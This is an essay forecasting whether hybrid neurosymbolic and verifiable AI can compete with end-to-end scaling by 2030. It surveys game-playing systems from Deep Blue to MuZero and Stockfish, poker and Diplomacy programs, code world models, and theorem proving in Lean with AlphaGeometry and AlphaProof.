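# Can Hybrid, Verifiable AI Keep Pace with End-to-End Scaling? The Track Record and a Forecast

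## What is being forecast: hybrid, end-to-end and verifiable systems

Artificial intelligence has two old traditions. Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols, such as logical formulas or the squares of a chessboard, by exact rules. Neural networks learn from data by adjusting a very large set of numerical weights until their outputs fit the examples. Symbolic methods led in the early decades, but neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s, and the language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. Some researchers now want to combine the two to improve reasoning and to build systems whose behaviour a person or a program can check.

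Hybrid AI is popular among researchers. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. The vast majority said no, and most thought a lot of symbolic AI would be needed, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* The poll measured opinion rather than performance, and judging the track record requires knowing which systems count as hybrid, end-to-end or verifiable.

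### A route planner, built three ways

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the traditional way to build a navigation tool, which is to map every street and intersection and then run a search algorithm over the map. The search algorithm is a symbolic component, meaning a part that applies exact rules to explicit symbols. Logic solvers, program interpreters and proof checkers are also symbolic components.

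Vafa and colleagues instead trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to give directions without a map or search procedure. They took the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides, generated routes between them, and wrote each route as a string of compass directions. The transformer learned to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. This is end-to-end learning, in which one network maps raw input to final output with no hand-designed steps in between.

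Google Maps needs both learned predictions and exact search to plan routes, which makes its planner a hybrid system. Much of the literature calls such systems "neurosymbolic". One of the neural networks in Google Maps predicts arrival times, and *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (2021) reports that it cut bad estimates by more than 40% in cities like Sydney. The roads are represented explicitly. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road graph with 200 million states, on which the fastest route is the one with the lowest total of predicted travel times.

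A guarantee requires a formal specification, which is a requirement precise enough for a machine to check. For a route, the specification might be that every move follows a street in the road graph in a permitted direction, and that the last move ends at the destination. A verifier is a program that establishes, by proof or by a bound on probability, that something meets its formal specification. The verifier for a single route is trivial, since it only has to follow the route through the graph.

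The end-to-end planner trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours, replacing the planner's chosen turn with a random legal one 1% of the time, and the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. A planner with the true map produces valid routes 100% of the time, however many detours there are. The end-to-end planner's performance under detours depended heavily on its training data. A version trained on random walks through the city still produced valid routes 74% of the time when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

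These were small networks in the style of GPT-2, and the result is now old. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) later examined the random-walk network and found a faithful map inside it, with nearly every intersection readable from its internal activity. The network nonetheless made an illegal move on 8.5% of long test rides and on 25.6% of rides with hostile detours. Its representations of different intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can dominate. So a network can contain the right knowledge and still not act on it. A checker with the road graph would catch all of those illegal moves without anyone having to understand the network.

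### Kautz's types

The two kinds of parts can be joined in many ways. The computer scientist Henry Kautz listed six, and his list is the usual starting point. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) restates it.

| Type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary network, with symbols such as words going in and coming out | A language model without tools |
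| 2 | A symbolic solver calls a network for guidance | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
| 3 | A network and a symbolic program each do their own part of the task | NS-VQA, which answers questions about pictures |
| 4 | Symbolic rules shape the network's training | The language model in AlphaGeometry, which learned from machine-generated geometry problems |
| 5 | Rules become penalties during training, or part of the network's weights | Logic Tensor Networks |
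| 6 | Full integration of symbolic reasoning and network | None, by Kautz's own account |

The types overlap. AlphaGeometry also runs a symbolic deduction engine while it solves a problem, so it would fit under Type 2 or 3 as well, and Scaraggi and colleagues note that the field has no single accepted taxonomy. For verification, a system's type number matters less than whether the exact rules still operate when the system runs. They do in Types 2 and 3, but in Type 5 they may have been absorbed into the weights, where nothing enforces them.

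### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The best-known argument against hybrids is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps in the short term, but progress later levels off. A breakthrough then comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up computation through search and learning.

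The reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats the available computation as fixed can improve a system only by adding human insight. But over slightly more than the length of a research project, the method that can use more computation comes to perform better.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on massive, deep search with hardly any learning. The successful Go programs combined search with a learned estimate of who is winning. By the definitions above, Deep Blue was mostly symbolic and the later Go programs were hybrids. In both games, the approach that lost was building in human advice about how to play. Popular retellings tend to omit this. In Scientific American's summary, the old chess programs lost to rivals that were "simply fed lots of game data", which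 is not what Sutton wrote.

So the bitter lesson implies trouble for hybrids whose symbolic part consists of human advice, but not for every hybrid. When the symbolic part is search, which improves as computation grows, the lesson if anything supports the hybrid approach.

Sutton seems to read it more broadly, and told Nature in 2025 that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Whether that objection covers proof checkers depends on what "manually crafted" means, because people wrote a proof checker's rules by hand, but those rules contain no advice on how to find a proof. The essay's closing point is a bigger problem for verified AI. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in simple accounts of space, objects or other agents because, he argues, the real world is endlessly complex. Yet the "guaranteed safe" designs for advanced AI rely on a world model,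 an explicit description of how the environment responds to actions. If people have to write that description by hand, the bitter lesson fully applies to it.

Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had merely moved to other parts of the work. Image-labelling networks work so well partly because people designed their front end to treat an object the same wherever it appears in the frame. Learning that from scratch would take many times more computation. People also choose the architecture and collect and label the training data. Brooks concluded that one should count all the resources a solution uses, including people, money and electricity.

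I find the two closer on the facts than their titles suggest.

Sutton already grants that modern vision networks have this kind of structure built in, and adds only that they need far less of it than their predecessors did. Brooks does not show that hand-built knowledge wins in the long run. The accounting rule still holds, though, and it applies to hybrids too, because an engineer who spends a month writing a formal specification also supplies human ingenuity that somebody has to pay for.

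### Knowledge, search and checking

The word "symbolic" lumps together things that respond quite differently to cheaper computation.

Built-in domain knowledge is human knowledge of how to do a task well, put directly into the system. One version of the Google Maps planner adds manually tuned penalties for routes that drivers would intuitively dislike, and Deep Blue had a human-tuned function for scoring chess positions. General search tries many possibilities and keeps the best. For example, the same shortest-path procedure works on a street map of Manhattan or any other graph. Exact checking determines whether a finished answer obeys the rules.

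Sutton's earlier essay, *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), uses Deep Blue to show the difference. The program verified its choice of move by searching a tree of possible moves, but it did not verify its scoring function. It also assumed that its description of what each move does was correct, which is harmless in chess because programmers can write down the consequences of a move exactly. The consequences of everyday actions are much harder to specify. The essay gives the example of taking a bagel to a colleague's office, where she may or may not be.

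Extra computation makes search deeper but does not improve a fixed piece of advice. It also makes a checker more valuable, because a network can propose a thousand answers and the checker can reject 999 of them. Exact tools also help train the networks. Partly for this reason, *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) calls symbolic methods "already central" to the development of frontier models.

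*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) raises the serious objection that hybrids still rely on a learned part that must perform flawlessly for the answers to be correct. This is true when a network translates a question into symbols and a solver accepts the translation without checking it. It is much less true when a checker tests the final output. A network that proposes routes could then fail nine times out of ten, and the user would still receive either a legal route or no route. Only the checker and the specification would have to be flawless, which is easier to achieve but still difficult.

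### What a proof covers

A hybrid system is not automatically verifiable. The search inside a route planner can provably return the fastest route for the travel times it receives, but a neural network predicts those times, and no proof shows that the predictions are correct. Even the check that a route is legal depends on the map. If a bridge closed this morning and the map still includes it, a route across the bridge will still pass the check.

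Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Penalties during training only encourage compliance, because the network can trade them off against other goals and they guarantee nothing about future inputs. A separate layer can enforce compliance by checking each output and rejecting any that violate the specification. But it enforces the specification only as written, and only if the symbols mean what the specification's author thought they meant.

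A system can satisfy its rules even if its learned concepts don't mean what they were intended to mean. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the network can satisfy the rule while representing pedestrians as red lights. If the same concepts were used in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, the error could kill someone. A related gap exists in Lean, a proof assistant (software in which people write proofs and a small trusted program checks them). Its reference manual warns users that whether a theorem has a valid proof is a separate question from what the theorem's statement means.

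*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) argues that hybrid systems are probably necessary for progress, but concedes that they are not a magic solution for trustworthiness, since formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

Conversely, an end-to-end system can produce verified outputs. The taxi network would do so with a route checker attached, without any redesign of the network.

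### Three outcomes for the end of 2030

The tests below all start from the three highest-ranked general AI systems, each from a different developer, on a leading independent capability index on December 31, 2030. Only systems that customers can use are eligible.

(a) The most capable general systems are themselves assurance-oriented, meaning their developers designed them from the start so outsiders can verify claims about their safety. This outcome is met if at least one of the three has a published formal specification and world model, and a gatekeeper that blocks any action the verifier cannot clear. The gatekeeper must cover the system's general use, and outsiders must be able to rerun the checks. The threshold of one system out of three is deliberately generous.

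(b) The most capable systems are end-to-end models, with or without tools, and verifiers check part of what they produce. This outcome holds if (a) fails and at least one of the three developers documents that a verifier routinely checks a stated class of output for customers, such as software or mathematical proofs, against a specification of what the output is supposed to do. Without the specification requirement, any compiler would qualify. Ordinary test suites and proof checkers used only in training do not count.

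(c) Verified systems survive only in narrow, high-stakes fields. This outcome holds if neither (a) nor (b) does and verified systems remain in use where a failure could kill people or cause huge financial losses, as in aviation or railway signalling. It also includes the very unlikely case in which they disappear even there, so that the three probabilities add up to one.

Narrow uses may well carry on under (a) and (b) too. What distinguishes (c) is that nothing else is left.

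### What counts as a hybrid success

To forecast from past cases, one also has to decide which of them the hybrids won, and people disagree about this even when they agree on what happened. Belle and Marcus use a broad definition that includes chatbots with code interpreters. The dispute over tool-using language models is largely about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true), a question Belle and Marcus raise in a footnote and leave open.

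Three counting rules make the choice explicit. Under the strict rule, a hybrid succeeds only if the best system in a field still contains hand-built domain knowledge in its symbolic part and does worse without that knowledge. Only knowledge that could be wrong counts, which includes a street map but excludes the rules of chess, because they define the game.

The middle rule requires only that the best system need a symbolic component, of any kind, for its top performance. The natural test is to remove the component and see whether the system still leads. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls today's best chess program, may qualify because it pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

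Under the loose rule, any exact tool counts, so a chatbot that runs a line of Python to multiply two numbers is a success for hybrids. The rule therefore barely distinguishes the approaches at the frontier, where such tools are widespread. The middle rule is the most informative of the three for forecasting because it tests whether the symbolic part contributes enough to justify including it.

Belle and Marcus would count even more systems as hybrid than the loose rule does. They describe AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as very much in the spirit of neurosymbolic modelling because its design includes geometric constraints. But if built-in geometry were enough, the image-labelling networks in Brooks's reply would also be hybrids, and hardly any end-to-end systems would be left for comparison.

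## Games: search guided by learned evaluation

These counting rules are easiest to apply to board games, because the rules of play are exact, nobody disputes who won, and researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how much strength it loses.

### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A program can't examine every continuation, so it has to choose which moves to examine and judge positions long before the game ends. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to do both.

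The program's single neural network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value between −1 and +1, which forecasts the winner. An exact procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to build a tree of possible continuations. For each move *a* from a position *s*, the tree stores the policy's probability P(s, a), the number of visits N(s, a), and the average value Q(s, a) of the positions reached through that move.

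The first step is selection. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum counts the visits to all moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far, while U is higher for moves that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely visited. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited move A 80 times and move B 20 times. If A has P = 0.6 and Q = 0.50, its Q + U is about 0.57. If B has P = 0.4 and Q = 0.45, its Q + U is about 0.64. The search therefore visits B next, although A has the better average.

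Eventually the walk reaches a position at the edge of the tree. In the expansion step, the program adds that position's legal moves to the tree with zero visits each. In the evaluation step, it runs the network once on the position to get a probability for each move and a value for the position. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played quick simulated games to the end at this point, but AlphaGo Zero uses only the network.

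In the last step, called backup, the program returns along the path it took, adds one to each move's visit count and updates each average with the new value, counting a good result for one player as a bad one for the other. After 1,600 rounds, which took about 0.4 seconds, it chooses a move according to the visit counts. In serious play it takes the most visited move.

The search also produces the training data. Its visit counts, turned into probabilities π, usually recommend much stronger moves than the network's own policy p. So the program plays against itself, records π at every position and the eventual winner z, and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

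(z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in v, the forecast of the winner. The second pulls the policy towards the moves the search rates highly, and the third discourages large weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, which yields better training data. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, uses the same loop, with a proof checker to verify its proofs.

### How much the search is worth

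Go programs have Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating D into an expected share of wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network without search, playing whichever move its policy liked best, had a rating of 3,055. With a gap of 2,130 points, the bare network should win about one game in 211,000. (The paper prints the formula with *exp* in place of the power of ten, which would make it one in 206. Only the power of ten fits the paper's own statement that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning.)

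The 211,000 figure is an extrapolation, and nobody played enough games to check it. The formula's prediction was close for a smaller rating gap. It predicts that AlphaGo Zero should win 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master, a related program rated 4,858 whose training started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 out of 100.

By the same formula, AlphaGo Zero's network without search would still win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion using search and 176 graphics processors. But it would rank below every version of AlphaGo in the comparison. AlphaGo Zero therefore easily meets the middle rule, under which the best system must need its symbolic component. It fails the strict rule, because its designers supplied no Go knowledge beyond the rules and facts that follow from them, such as the symmetry of the board.

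### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Deep Blue contained far more human knowledge. Sutton attributes its victory to massive search, but *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, gives a more mixed account. After Kasparov beat the first version 4–2 in 1996, the builders judged its search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They expanded it from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, some of them aimed at weaknesses Kasparov had exposed. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, and the new machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its long searches. Because knowledge and search improved together, the 1997 result cannot show which mattered more.

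Nobody found successful hand-written heuristics of this kind for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games. The first AlphaGo therefore learned from human expert games and then from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the 2016 paper on the program, reports that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. DeepMind then removed one human contribution after another.

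| Program | Human features | Human games | Rules supplied to the search | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Over 8,000, in the evaluation | Yes, for openings | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo (2015–16) | Some, as network inputs | Yes, for training | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None beyond the board's grid and symmetry | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None beyond the basic rules | No | Yes | Yes |
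| MuZero (2019) | None | No | No | Yes |

Training without human games made the program stronger. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program beat it within the first day of training. After three days, the self-taught program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

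AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against the 2016 version of Stockfish. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network narrowed the search to the few most promising lines.

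*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, looks ahead without using the rules of the game. It turns the board into a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and learns to predict how each move would change them. The tree search runs on these predictions. MuZero still gets the legal moves in the current position and the final result from the real game. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go.

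This last removal hurts verification most. A person can read AlphaZero's search tree as a set of legal continuations. MuZero's hidden states need not correspond to any real board, because training only requires them to give good predictions of moves, values and rewards. MuZero played no worse without an exact, readable world model, which is evidence against the idea that competition alone will push developers towards explicit world models.

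Search also matters less in some games than in others. MuZero's Go play kept improving as its search time increased up to ten seconds, a hundred times as long as in training. On Atari video games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy did well even with a single simulation.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess engine developed by volunteers, began with a hand-written evaluation. Its 2016 version scored positions by adding up features such as king safety and pawn structure. The developers introduced a neural network in 2020 and removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in Stockfish 16.1. The network is small and needs little compute. A move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting over.

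Human heuristics continued to influence Stockfish through its training data for a little longer. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that Stockfish 16's network learned from the scores of an older Stockfish that used human heuristics. Stockfish 18's network was then trained on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. For Stockfish 19, the current version, the developers rescored all the training positions with a Leela network.

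The search stayed, including some human knowledge built into it. The 2016 version used null-move pruning, which stops searching a line if a player would still be doing well after passing. The rule assumes that having to move is never a disadvantage, which is false in some endgames. Other pruning rules relied on the approximate values of the pieces. Recent versions still largely use the same core algorithm, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

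This gives hybrids a claim to success even under the strict rule. On April 19, 2026, Stockfish had a rating of 3,652 on a leading computer-chess list and Leela had 3,444, a gap at which Stockfish should score about 77%. Leela's search contains much less chess-specific knowledge. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pruning rules, because the engines also differ in their networks and hardware. Only removing the rules from the current Stockfish would show how much they contribute. Still, the bitter lesson seems to have applied to the evaluation function long before it applied to the search.

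Both leading engines are hybrids. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, so the approach is still improving.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a large enough network could do without search, using a transformer with 270 million parameters. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, which produced 15.3 billion labels. The transformer learned to predict those scores. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without looking further ahead.

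The network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of the test puzzles, and fewer than 2% of the puzzles began from a position in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the result. Its rating against bots was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that humans tend to resign lost games while bots play on, and that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

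The network's results in a tournament with other programs show what search still adds.

| Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero (value network) | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (value network) | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

Leela's network gained 440 points from 400 simulations per move. That is far less than AlphaGo Zero's gain of 2,130 points, but the two comparisons differ in the game, the amount of search and the method of choosing a move without search.

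The transformer's strength also comes from search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds computing each training label, or about 24 years for all of them. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a strong engine and is unlikely to do much better than that engine. The transformer also sometimes relies on Stockfish during play. In an overwhelmingly winning position, it may switch between winning plans without finishing the game, so when it rates each of its top five moves at least 99% likely to win, the program uses Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them.

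*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) found similar strength in a Llama language model trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2630 against 2682 for Ruoss and colleagues' network in the same tests. Training can evidently move much of what search discovers into a network's weights. But the search still has to be done at some point, and the strongest players also search during the game.

### Poker and Diplomacy

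Poker is harder for this kind of search because players cannot see one another's cards. The value of a bet depends on what opponents infer from it, and that depends on which other hands the player would have bet the same way. MuZero's method does not directly address games with hidden information.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, used a different method, counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and, for each decision, keeps a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, called its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium. A player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy and alternates seats cannot lose on average, whatever the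 opponent does.

Libratus and Pluribus each computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and refined it by search during play. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands in 2017. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, although the guarantee against losing does not extend to games with more than two players. Neither program used a neural network, so they are successes for symbolic methods rather than for hybrids. DeepStack, which also beat professionals at the two-player game, combined search with neural networks.

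Diplomacy adds conversation to the game. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's Cicero (2022) used a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to negotiate and a separate planner to choose moves. The planner predicted what everyone would do, searched for a good reply that stayed close to human play, and passed the intended moves to the language model, which wrote messages to match. Filters then discarded bad messages. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

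Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis cited Cicero as a neurosymbolic system whose success came from careful structure as well as data and computation. Defenders of scaling replied that its language model would have been among the largest in the world a few years earlier, and that its elaborate filters removed only 15.5% of messages. They expected larger and simpler systems to make such parts unnecessary.

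Cicero needed both, and its result alone doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Arguing about the filters doesn't help, because the middle rule depends on whether Cicero would still win without the planner, and a low rate of discarded messages is not evidence about that. It is best to leave Cicero out of any tally that must assign each system to one side.

### Language models that play and language models that write the rules

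General language models have been surprisingly poor at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it evaluated, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611. Players at world champion level on that site are rated above 2800. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* still named o3, the winner of a 2025 exhibition tournament, as the best reasoning model at chess. According to the paper, no language model was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words.

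An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, reached a chess rating of roughly 1,700 just by predicting the next move in a written record of the game. These results do not cover models released since April 2026. Any model allowed to run Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish, but that would count as a hybrid success only under the loose rule.

A language model can also write code that a search algorithm uses to play a game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in English and records of five matches. The model wrote the rules as Python code, with functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move and the final score. Automatic tests checked the code against the recorded matches and returned any errors to the model for correction. Tree search then used the finished code to play the game.

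The test covered ten games, four of them invented so that the model could not have seen them before. The hybrid beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten. It won in all five games where players can see the whole position. In those five, it played about as well as the same search running on the true rules, so the language model's translation of the rules barely weakened its play.

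Games with hidden cards were harder. For gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the code failed many of its tests even after 500 calls to the language model. The hybrid still outplayed Gemini, but Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini being a very weak player. The hybrid lost only at Hand of war, a newly invented card game.

Here the language model writes the game's rules as code and the search uses that code to look ahead, so nobody has to write the world model by hand. This partly answers Sutton's objection to hand-built accounts of the world. Smaller models may also be able to write the code, which is the aim of *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026). The search then plays well without further training, but only if the code has the rules right.

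### Strength without a guarantee

Endgame tablebases list the correct result for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Programmers build them by starting from every checkmate and working backwards to find all the positions that lead there by force. Stockfish can consult them during a game. They cover roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ positions, while *Learning to Play* puts the total for chess at 10⁴⁷. An engine depends on a network's estimates for positions outside the tablebases, unless search can follow a forced win to the end.

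In Go, those estimates had a serious flaw. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites work by Tony Wang and colleagues, who trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. It was not good at Go in general, but it lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help during the games.

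KataGo's rules were exact and its search worked as designed. But the search covers only a tiny part of the game tree, and the same network selects that part and evaluates the positions where the search stops. If the network misjudges the ring in all of those positions, averaging more of them will not correct the mistake. Members of the same research group later tried three kinds of defence, including training KataGo-style networks against the attack, and newly trained adversaries defeated all three.

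So a program can be far stronger than any human and still lose to a plan that a human can carry out. Its rating measures average results against ordinary opponents, but a guarantee must also hold against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses in the program.

The code world models have a similar weakness in how they are tested. Lehrach and colleagues describe the code as a verifiable specification of the game, but the tests compare it only with a sample of play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examined what happens when both the written rules and the sample leave something out. The test game had a tiebreak rule that decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. Code without the rule could pass every test on the sampled games, and it correctly described more than 98% of the positions in actual play. But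 a program using such code won only 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, while a program that also had the true rules won 49.5%.

The expected harm is the cost of the missing rule multiplied by the chance that the sample misses it:

harm = cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the share of random games in which the rule comes up, and N is the number of games in the sample. If r is 2.5%, a sample of five games misses the rule 88% of the time, while a sample of 100 misses it only 8% of the time. If the rule comes up once in a million random games, even a sample of 100 would almost always miss it.

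More examples did not help the language model either. It translated the rules it was given but never worked out the missing one, even from examples chosen to reveal it. Choosing better test games did help. In a second, purpose-built game, a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks but then lost every match. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games in the test with a game played by a trusted planner, the test caught the fault. The planner could expose the fault because it already had the correct rules, which are available for a board game but not for most of the world.

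## Theorem proving: learned proof search with an exact checker

Mathematics is one of the few fields outside games where the rules are fully known. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and a program can check every step. The hard part is finding the steps. If learned networks and exact checkers work well together anywhere, they should do so in mathematics.

### A small proof in Lean

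Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). The example below, adapted from one by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, proves that the square of an odd number is odd.

```
import Mathlib

def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
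  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the mathematicians' shared library of definitions and proofs. The second defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and the third states the theorem. The last four lines are the proof. The *intro* command takes the k for which n = 2k + 1. The *use* command names 2k² + 2k as the number meant to play the same role for n × n. The *rw* command replaces n with 2k + 1, which leaves the equation (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, and *ring* proves that equation by ordinary algebra. Lean turns these commands into a complete proof in its own low-level language, and the kernel, the small trusted program at Lean's core, accepts or rejects it.

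Suppose a model writes *use 2 * k * k + k* instead. Lean accepts the step because any whole number is allowed there, but the remaining equation is false for every k above zero, so *ring* fails and Lean reports what it could not prove. The model can then try another expression. Once a proof passes, it and the theorem become a training example, and further training makes the model more likely to choose well on similar problems.

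Lean checked that the bad choice was a legal step, but not whether it led to a dead end. As in Go, a learned model has to estimate which legal steps are promising, and several provers use tree search for the same reason. Other provers write a whole proof at once and repair it using the error messages.

### Guide, reward and certificate

A checker can do three jobs. It can guide the search by rejecting illegal steps and showing what is left to prove. It can supply the reward in training, since a proof either passes or fails, however convincing it looks. It can also certify the finished proof, so that nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote it.

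A checker can do one of these jobs without the other. A developer could train a model on rewards from Lean and then have it write proofs in English that no program checks. A model could also find a proof entirely in English, and someone could translate it into Lean a month later. That certificate would be just as good, but it would not have made the model stronger. Under the middle counting rule, a certificate issued afterwards doesn't count because the system performs as well without it, though it is nearly all that matters for whether people can verify what AI produces.

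### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, combines a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies a fixed set of geometric and algebraic rules to the facts in a diagram until it proves the goal or can derive no new facts. If it can't prove the goal, the language model proposes an extra construction, such as a new point, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram.

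A textbook problem shows why the extra point helps. In a triangle ABC with AB and AC equally long, the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The model might add the midpoint D of BC, a step that the engine's rules don't provide. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so the engine can conclude that they are congruent and that the two angles are equal.

DeepMind tested the engine with and without a language model on 30 olympiad geometry problems. The engine solved 14 alone, 15 with constructions from GPT-4, and 25 with the trained model, which is close to the average for a human gold medallist. GPT-4 solved none without the engine. AlphaGeometry easily passes the middle rule on this evidence, at least for its time.

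The symbolic engine doesn't benefit from modern hardware as much as the neural network does. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, found that AlphaGeometry spent 63.8% of its running time on the symbolic part, although that part accounted for only 19.3% of the arithmetic. Graphics processors are built for the large, regular multiplications in neural networks, whereas logical deduction accesses memory irregularly. Sutton's bitter lesson depends on methods being able to use cheaper computation, and symbolic deduction currently does this less well than neural networks. Wan and colleagues designed a processor that runs such workloads 12 to 50 times faster than graphics processors, so this disadvantage may not be permanent.

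AlphaProof covers mathematics more broadly because it works in Lean, and it uses the checker for all three jobs. Its network proposes proof steps and estimates how hard the remaining goals are, and a tree search selects which goals to try next. Contest problems in Lean were scarce, so DeepMind used autoformalization (machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a proof assistant's language) to turn English problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements, and the kernel could still check the results.

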